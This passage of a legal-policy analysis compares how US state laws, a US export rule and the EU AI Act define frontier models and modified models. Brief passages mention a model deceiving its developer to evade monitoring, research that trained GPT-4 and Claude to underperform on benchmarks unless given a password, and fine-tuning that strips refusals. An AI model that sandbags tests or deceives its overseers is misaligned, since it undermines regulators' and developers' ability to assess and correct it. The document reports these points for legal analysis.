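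Developers of open-weight models, including Meta, objected that they could not be responsible for what strangers did with published weights. The bill partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The duty of care also applied to derivatives they did not control. There was a good reason for this, since a developer chooses whether to publish its weights and can test beforehand how easily someone could remove the safeguards. But nobody can foresee everything a stranger might do to a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of further training, which is more than outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train the original GPT-4. The clause probably would not have covered a distilled model, which has its own weights and is hard to describe as a copy.

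Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

### An export rule for weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that mostly concerned chips. It also required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

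The covered product here was a file containing the model's weights. A foreign customer who used the model through an API did not receive that file, so the access was not an export of the weights.

Published weights were exempt, so a developer needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign company but not to post them online. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and a licence cannot control a file that anyone can download. The department also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. Its reasoning resembled market definition, because it depended on what a foreign buyer could get instead. The exemption would have covered more closed models as open-weight models improved, without anyone amending the rule.

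Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and promised a replacement. The guidance it issued that day dealt with chips, including the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and added no controls on model weights.

### Three states adopt one definition

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws are a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their most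 advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere.

The core definitions are worded almost identically. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A model trained with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning.

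The outcome is different when another company does the later training. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, puts most duties on a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> makes it a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has those duties for it.

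New York legislators copied this wording. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a shorter clause that covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of one. Because those specifications include the original training run, a regulator could argue that the second company is covered in Illinois. A court would probably read the two clauses alike, since Illinois followed California closely elsewhere. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

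### Distilled models

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in June 2025, dealt directly with distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The act covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site, it also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

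The amendment removed this test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, repeals the original article and replaces it with one closely based on SB 53. Under the definitions all three states now share, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators might try to add the computing used to train the larger model, but the words about modifying "a preceding foundation model" fit distillation badly, because it produces a new network and does not modify the old one.

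The original clause would also have been hard to enforce. A regulator would have had to prove which model supplied the outputs, and a company that distils a competitor's model through an API has a strong incentive to hide the source.

### Deployment and internal use

All three laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...". This includes offering the model through an API or an app, licensing it to be built into another program, and publishing its weights. It does not include giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access mainly for research.

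A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. None of the laws defines a substantial modification. Instead, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a set of safety procedures that must explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The 2002 judgment similarly let Microsoft decide which code counted as Windows, but an AI developer has less freedom because it must publish its criterion and then comply with it. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to write a framework, so for them the phrase has no definition.

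In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. The state laws make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

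A company that keeps its best model for its own staff has not deployed it and need not publish a transparency report. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Matteo Pistillo of the research organisation Apollo Research notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

The state laws reach these models in other ways. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, whether or not they have released the model. These incidents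 include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. Pistillo contrasts SB 53, which expressly names internal use, with the EU's AI Act, which does not.

### Duties that depend on revenue

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws compare as follows:

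| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Later fine-tuning counts toward 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate test for distilled models | No | No, though the original act had one | No |
| Duties for models used only internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
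| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Further duties of large developers | Framework, published risk summaries, reports on internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | Same, plus a disclosure statement, a fee and an annual outside audit |

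The basic transparency report gives only the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A smaller developer can therefore release a frontier model without publishing anything about how it tested the model for catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

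New York's penalties also depend on size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. A separate clause fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, although the act defines large developers, not large models.

Revenue is easier to audit than training compute, but it measures commercial success. A new company that raised $2 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and earned nothing would not be "large". The label also comes late, since a company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes large in January 2028. New York's original test counted what a company had spent on computing, which was closer to the activity that worried legislators. The amendment replaced it with the revenue test, according to Morrison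 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

California's legislature expected SB 53's definitions to become outdated. It wrote in the bill that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, considering whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered and whether outsiders can check this. The department can't change the definitions itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers were covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

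### The case for regulating the developer

The state laws use revenue to narrow rules about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before any governor had signed one, wanted the scope clause to cover companies instead of models. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that a trigger could also combine spending with compute.

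Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to proxies in general, but they think training compute is becoming a poor one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better when given more computing time per question, which a training threshold does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, based on an estimate of its size in a Microsoft paper. That is weak evidence, because the number of weights does not determine the amount of training, but o1-mini's results do suggest that size had become a less reliable guide to ability.

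*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains what regulators could lose as AI progress depends less on larger runs of pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. When those runs were the main source of progress, regulators could follow the chips and electricity to see who was building a stronger model and roughly predict how strong it would be.

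Compute is also hard to count. The state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several others:

- whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data;
- whether to count work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point;
- whether to count an experimental technique that did not improve the model;
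- how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, since all its use might then be training;
- whether a model below the threshold should be covered if a covered model designed its architecture.

They accept that regulators could answer all of these questions, but they worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. They also worry that developers will arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

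Defining covered models by their dangerous abilities instead of by compute would discourage companies from looking for those abilities, and the public currently relies on companies to find them. The abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A capable model with no knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. They compare AI developers to banks, whose mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug makers are different, they argue, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous once it has shipped. American law regulates drugs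 product by product but often regulates banks as institutions.

They claim that a developer-based rule makes it unnecessary to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. If it must publish a specification of how its models should behave, it could write one for all of them or several for different groups, as long as every public model has one.

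This works for those duties, but the Windows litigation shows its limits. The 1995 decree applied to one named company, yet the parties fought for years over what an "other product" was, because a duty depended on the answer. A rule that covers a developer avoids such disputes only if none of its duties depends on telling one model from another. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention, without endorsing it, a possible duty to disclose, between regular reports, any major decision likely to bring a substantial increase in capability or risk. Lawyers would then argue about whether an increase in danger was "substantial" instead of whether a model was "new", which is an improvement because the danger is what the rule is meant to address.

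The sample trigger has a similar problem. It covers spending on "advanced" models meant to match or exceed typical human thinking, a much vaguer test than a number of operations. A company that builds both chatbots and self-driving cars would have to divide its budget between covered and uncovered research. This may seldom matter, because by the paper's estimate five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and most of them probably spend far more than the minimum.

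As an intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and regulating all of its activities. The three state laws are similar but narrower, because a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. A small, capable model from the same company can remain outside the framework.

### Corporate groups, small firms and modifiers

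A company could try to avoid a spending or revenue threshold by dividing itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already handle this in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies. The state laws count the revenue of all of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which may cover two companies that split a training run. A large technology company might supply most of a laboratory's money and chips, but its revenue counts only if it controls the laboratory, and the definitions do not explain how much influence amounts to control.

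Small firms with dangerous models are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They admit that they have no very good answer, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue that the most advanced companies would still need rules of their own, which is a persuasive reason to have a developer-based rule but not to rely on it alone. The state laws, with their fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, have the same gap.

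Those who modify another developer's model fall outside both designs. A company that downloads published weights and spends $200,000 on removing the safeguards is far below $1 billion in research or 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 1047 would have made the original developer partly responsible. The state laws keep a little of that approach, because they define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk to include risks to which deployment materially contributes. A large developer that publishes its weights therefore has good reason to include altered versions in its risk assessment. The state laws require it to describe and follow its own approach to the risk, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a general duty of reasonable care.

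### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the next day (Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act.

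The state laws use revenue only to separate large frontier developers from the rest. The federal draft makes a revenue threshold part of the definition of "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a company with little revenue could escape the rules entirely, however large its model. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Courts would then have to decide whether a state rule for companion chatbots, for example, regulated a model or the service built on it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

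On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework. Its requirements, including model cards, increase with the size of the developer, according to Obernolte's office. As of early October 2026, Congress had not enacted it or any other statute defining a frontier model or developer.

Federal officials may be deciding which models to restrict without a published definition. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. The group campaigns for a federal law and so has an interest in portraying the current arrangement as arbitrary. But LawAI, a legal research organisation, also criticised the government for responding to one company with powers "not designed with anything like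 frontier AI systems in mind". A compute threshold may misjudge a model's danger, but a developer can at least work out before training whether it will apply.

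## Modified models under the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The American state laws have no separate rule for a company that alters another company's frontier model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states that others may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. But the Act contains no test for when this happens or when whoever made the change takes on a provider's duties. In April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, proposed a test based on how much computing the modification used. It published a revised version that July.

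### Which models are general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on "significant generality" but gives no way to measure it. The preamble adds that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (learned numbers such as weights) and was trained on a large amount of data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute because it is a single number that rises roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word), so a model with a billion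 parameters would reach 10<sup>23</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations to transcribe speech meets it, but the Commission would not treat the model as general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A smaller model counts if it is unusually versatile. The April draft had set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest of its reference examples, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

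The draft had also named models that only write code as an example of narrow models outside the rules. Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a management professor, objected in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that code runs hospitals, banks and weapons, so a coding model performs many tasks in many fields. The final list of narrow models includes chess and weather models but no coding models, and the Commission counts code as text.

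The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission can also revise them, although their main points seem not to have changed. The Digital Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 and left the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same criterion of 10<sup>23</sup>. The European Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated July 18, 2025, so the later dates are probably mistakes.

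### The presumption at 10<sup>25</sup>

A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins.

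A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with test results showing that its model is well behind the leaders. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with strong filters still poses the risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

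The meaning of "most advanced" changes as models improve. Hacker and Holweg feared that a dangerous model would drop out of the class, without itself changing, whenever someone released a better one, so they argued for a roughly fixed level. The Commission expects the level to rise over time. Its approach follows the wording of the Act more closely, but Hacker and Holweg's worry is reasonable because old models remain in use and developers may maintain them less carefully.

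The guidelines also settle several of the disputes about counting that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised in the United States:

- Developers must count the computing used to generate artificial training data that is not public, including discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100.
- If a developer merges the weights of several models, it must count the training of each.
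- Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, or the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one.

Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold, and still have estimated within the allowed margin.

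### One model for its whole life

The Act requires providers to keep a model's documentation up to date and to manage systemic risks throughout its life, so they need to know when one model ends and another begins. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release. The April draft would have applied the one-third threshold to the original provider's changes as well. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final threshold applies only to other companies.

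Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then uses another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning that greatly improves its reasoning. The provider still has one model. Treating both versions as one model makes it harder to escape duties by renaming a product, and the provider doesn't have to restart its paperwork for each version. However, versions with very different abilities may count as the same model. Hacker and Holweg would have looked for differences in kind, such as a new way of reasoning or a new pattern of risk on standard tests, and treated a new version number as a hint. Their approach is closer to ordinary usage but would require a judgement for every release.

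The guidelines are less clear about a provider that distils its own large model into a small one. The Commission cites distillation as a reason to interpret "model" broadly, which suggests that the two might count as one model. But it also exempts providers from counting the larger model's training compute, which would hardly matter if the smaller model inherited the larger one's classification. If another company does the distilling, the result is fairly clearly that company's model.

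### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which the cluster of 10,000 chips from the American example would need about 23 days to reach.

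Developers often keep their compute totals secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if it does not.

| Original training compute | Line if the modifier knows the total | Line if it does not |
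|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The fallback is much stricter, so customers who modify a model can face extra duties if its developer keeps the training total secret. For example, using 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to modify the model in the third row makes the modifier a provider if the original total is secret, but not if the developer publishes it.

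Almost all fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold. Suppose the insurer from the invented case trains model M on 100,000 claims letters of 1,000 tokens each, three times over. If M has 600 billion parameters and took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the fine-tuning takes about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The one-third threshold is more than 18,000 times higher, and the fallback is about 3,000 times higher. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

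Reinforcement learning could make those circumstances more common. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the pretraining stage may have accounted for 40% of the total training compute for OpenAI's o1. A company that did the same to somebody else's pretrained model would use two-thirds as much compute as the pretraining did, well over the one-third threshold. The Commission calls its criterion "primarily forward-looking".

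If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider must only document the modification, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risks. A short guide by another law firm, Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), leaves out the case of systemic risk.

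### Why a third?

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, and it wanted to treat models equally whatever their size. When the number of parameters stays the same, a modifier in effect meets the threshold by training on at least a third as much data as the original developer did.

The EU's one-third threshold is a rough measure of how much someone has reworked a model, but it can be a poor guide to the result. A company that uses 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to modify a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> becomes a provider, while one that uses 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to modify a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> does not, even though that modification alone took more computing than training many of the models the Act presumes to have systemic risk. The fixed line of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in California's SB 1047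 would have been stricter than the EU rule for models trained with more than 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more lenient for smaller ones.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is also a poor indicator of how the change affects its risks. A developer could use half the original compute to teach a model another twenty languages and barely change its ability to help with weapons. Hacker and Holweg point out that very light fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes unexpectedly and well beyond what the training was meant to affect. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can also remove a model's refusals. Changes to a system prompt, a safety filter or the documents a model looks up use no training compute.

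A company could fine-tune a model with systemic risk on posts from a forum full of hate speech, without any involvement from the original provider. If the company does not count as a provider, no one has to assess the new risks. The strict rules for high-risk systems would not apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system.

The guidelines partly answer this. The Commission justifies placing duties on those who make large modifications by saying that the original provider could not reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and cover them in its risk assessment. That would resemble SB 1047's clause on derivatives. But only providers of models with systemic risk must make this assessment, so a small harmful modification to a model trained with less than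 10<sup>25</sup> operations may be nobody's responsibility under these rules.

The Commission opened another gap when it revised its draft. According to Hacker and Holweg, the April version would also have made a modifier a provider if its modification brought the total training compute past 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the first time. They approved of this condition because it stopped companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing the work. The final guidelines dropped it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the criterion it is not a provider and need not notify anyone. The American state laws have the same problem at their higher threshold. The Commission could still argue that the modification caused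 a significant change, since its criterion is only indicative, but the second company would have had little warning.

Some modified models come under other parts of the Act. Hacker and Holweg read the Act to mean that an employer that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, whether or not it has altered the model. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027, as Mayer Brown explains.

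### Compute plus a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler rules before proposing their own. A regulator could treat all fine-tuning as a substantial modification until thorough tests showed that the risks had not changed. This approach suits a law based on risk, but few small companies could afford the tests. Or the regulator could rely on compute alone, as the Commission does, and accept that it will miss some dangerous changes.

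Hacker and Holweg's "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold and adds a check for serious new or increased risks from modifications below it. The modifier carries out this check using methods from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Either a large modification or a major risk makes the modifier a provider, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. Hacker and Holweg concede that one-third may seem too high a threshold, but think it is defensible in combination with the scan.

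They apply the test to several kinds of change:

| Change to a model | One-third rule alone | With the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run on well-chosen industrial data | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Small fine-tuning run on news reports of accusations against named people | Not a provider | Provider, because the model may invent accusations |
| Small fine-tuning run on hate speech | Not a provider | Provider |
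| Altering weights to remove refusals | Not a provider | Provider, if the scan shows a major increase in risk |
| Letting the model look up an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Letting it look up a nuclear regulator's files | Not a provider | Probably a provider |
| A system prompt that orders hate speech | Not a provider | Provider |

Hacker and Holweg argue that a factory should not become a provider by giving a model access to its maintenance manuals, even if the manuals are out of date and a worker is injured. Their scan of consequences would seem to make the factory a provider because the injury is serious. However, the tests that providers must run would mostly compare the model's answers with the manuals, and the answers would match. The fault is in the surrounding system, and the factory already has a reason to fix it because it would have to compensate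 the worker. They would therefore treat a company that adds document lookup to a model as a provider only if the results could be catastrophic.

That is sensible, but it means the scan is not enough on its own, because somebody also has to judge whether a provider's duties would reduce the risk. The same problem weakens some of the other results. For a model without systemic risk, the main duties are to document a modification and summarise its training data. Someone who writes a hateful system prompt has no training data to summarise, and making them a model provider would do little for the people they target. The test is most useful when someone modifies a model with systemic risk using few resources, because they would then have to assess and reduce the danger.

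A modifier must also carry out the scan to learn whether the rules apply to it, and what counts as a "major risk" is debatable. A careless company may find no such risk because it did not look. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the same objection to defining models by their dangerous abilities.

Regulators could avoid part of this difficulty by running the same tests on the original and modified models. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original version for such comparisons, though mainly to establish who caused a harm. If only the modified model accuses innocent people, for example, the modifier is probably at fault. Comparing test results would fit the Commission's underlying standard of a "significant change" better than measuring compute does, and the Commission has said that it may in future use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to decide whether a model is general-purpose.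 But regulators would have to choose the tests and decide how large a difference is significant. Modifiers would also learn whether their change met the standard only after making it.

The definition will also matter in compensation claims. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want courts to use one concept for both laws, so that a new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. The Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability, so a court could hold a company responsible for a small but harmful modification far below the one-third threshold.

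### Avoiding the Act

Yew and colleagues wrote their catalogue of avoidance strategies before the Commission published the final guidelines, which affect the strategies in different ways.

Under the guidelines, a company can retrain a general-purpose model quite heavily without becoming a provider, so it has little regulatory reason to steer the model with prompts instead. Separate companies can also still use distillation to keep their compute count low, because the Commission excluded the larger model's training from that count. The Commission can still designate a distilled model as having systemic risk, but it must first assess the model's capabilities. Hacker and Holweg would have presumed that a distilled model has the larger model's capabilities.

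Other ways to avoid the Act's obligations are now more limited. Yew and colleagues worried that companies would claim the Act's exemptions for open-source models while keeping real control, since the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission's definition excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. It also excludes models that people can use only on the developer's own paid or ad-funded site. Presenting a product for schools as general-purpose may not work either. Under draft guidance from May 2026, summarised by Mayer Brown, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes the high-risk uses.

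Testing creates a different incentive. Providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations can use weak benchmark results to argue that their models do not belong in the systemic-risk class, so they may prefer tests on which the models do badly, and could even train a model to do badly. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to perform at chosen levels on a benchmark when given a password. They compare this to the devices that Volkswagen fitted to its cars to reduce emissions during official tests.

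One weakness of compute totals is that the company doing the training keeps the records. When training is spread across many organisations' machines, the total may be hard for anyone to calculate, which could give a developer a plausible excuse for not recognising that it had crossed the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and impose fines. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

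Some ways of avoiding the Act's duties only move them to someone else. A developer outside the EU can clearly prohibit others from using its model there, and Weil advises American companies that want to stay out of scope to put this in their contracts. If a customer then sells a product containing the model in the EU, the customer becomes the model's provider, with duties it may be badly placed to meet because it did not train the model.

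### What a numerical line buys

Defenders of the Commission's approach usually argue that companies can predict the result. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the 10<sup>23</sup> criterion is fairly straightforward and should be easy for companies to check. Hacker and Holweg also defend compute thresholds as a clear line, and argue that alternatives such as benchmark scores or parameter counts are crude too.

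This defence is convincing for most modifiers. The insurer could misestimate its compute by a factor of a thousand and still know, without hiring a lawyer or testing the model, that it is not a provider. Examining the modification's consequences could not give it that certainty.

Predictability is less useful to the few companies near a threshold, which need it most. They may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, their estimate may be off by 30%, and the Commission can depart from its own criterion in exceptional cases. Predictability also doesn't help people harmed by a modification that uses little compute, because the modifier can be equally sure that it has no duty to check for the danger.

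## Hosted access and bundles: where a model ends and a service begins, 2019 to 2026

The EU's threshold for modified models is based on how much computing was used to make a change, but a regulator who applies it must already know which part of a product is the model. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions or switching off its filters may change the model, or only the service around it. Sun and colleagues argue that the European Commission's guidelines leave this uncertain because they do not clearly define "AI model". To find a definition, the researchers screened 896 academic papers, 37 of which met their criteria, and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents.

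### The OECD's changing definitions

Most of the official definitions they found come from texts of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI standards are not binding. The OECD adapted ideas from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes "agents" that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Some agents contain a model in the everyday sense, a picture of the world that helps them predict what they cannot see, such as food going off in a closed fridge. This kind of model predicts the results of possible actions but does not choose between them.

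In 2019 an OECD expert group divided an AI system into sensors, actuators (the parts that carry out actions) and "operational logic", which turns input into output. The group described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", although the text still described a model as a representation.

Sun and colleagues use a recommendation service to show what the 2022 diagram left out. The model predicts what each user will like, while other parts of the service collect live data about users and add paid promotions before anything appears on screen. Those other parts had no clear place in the diagram, because it showed inputs running straight from the outside world into the model.

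By 2024 the OECD had widened "model" to also include systems that learn to act without representing the world. The 2024 document describes a model in five ways, among them a component of a system, a representation, and any function that turns inputs into outputs. Under one description the model predicts what would happen, and under another it decides what to do.

This did little harm in a text that imposed no duties, and the OECD said its definition deliberately left out liability. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system in 2023, and the AI Act adopted much of the same wording in 2024. The Act gave different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, without a general definition of a model.

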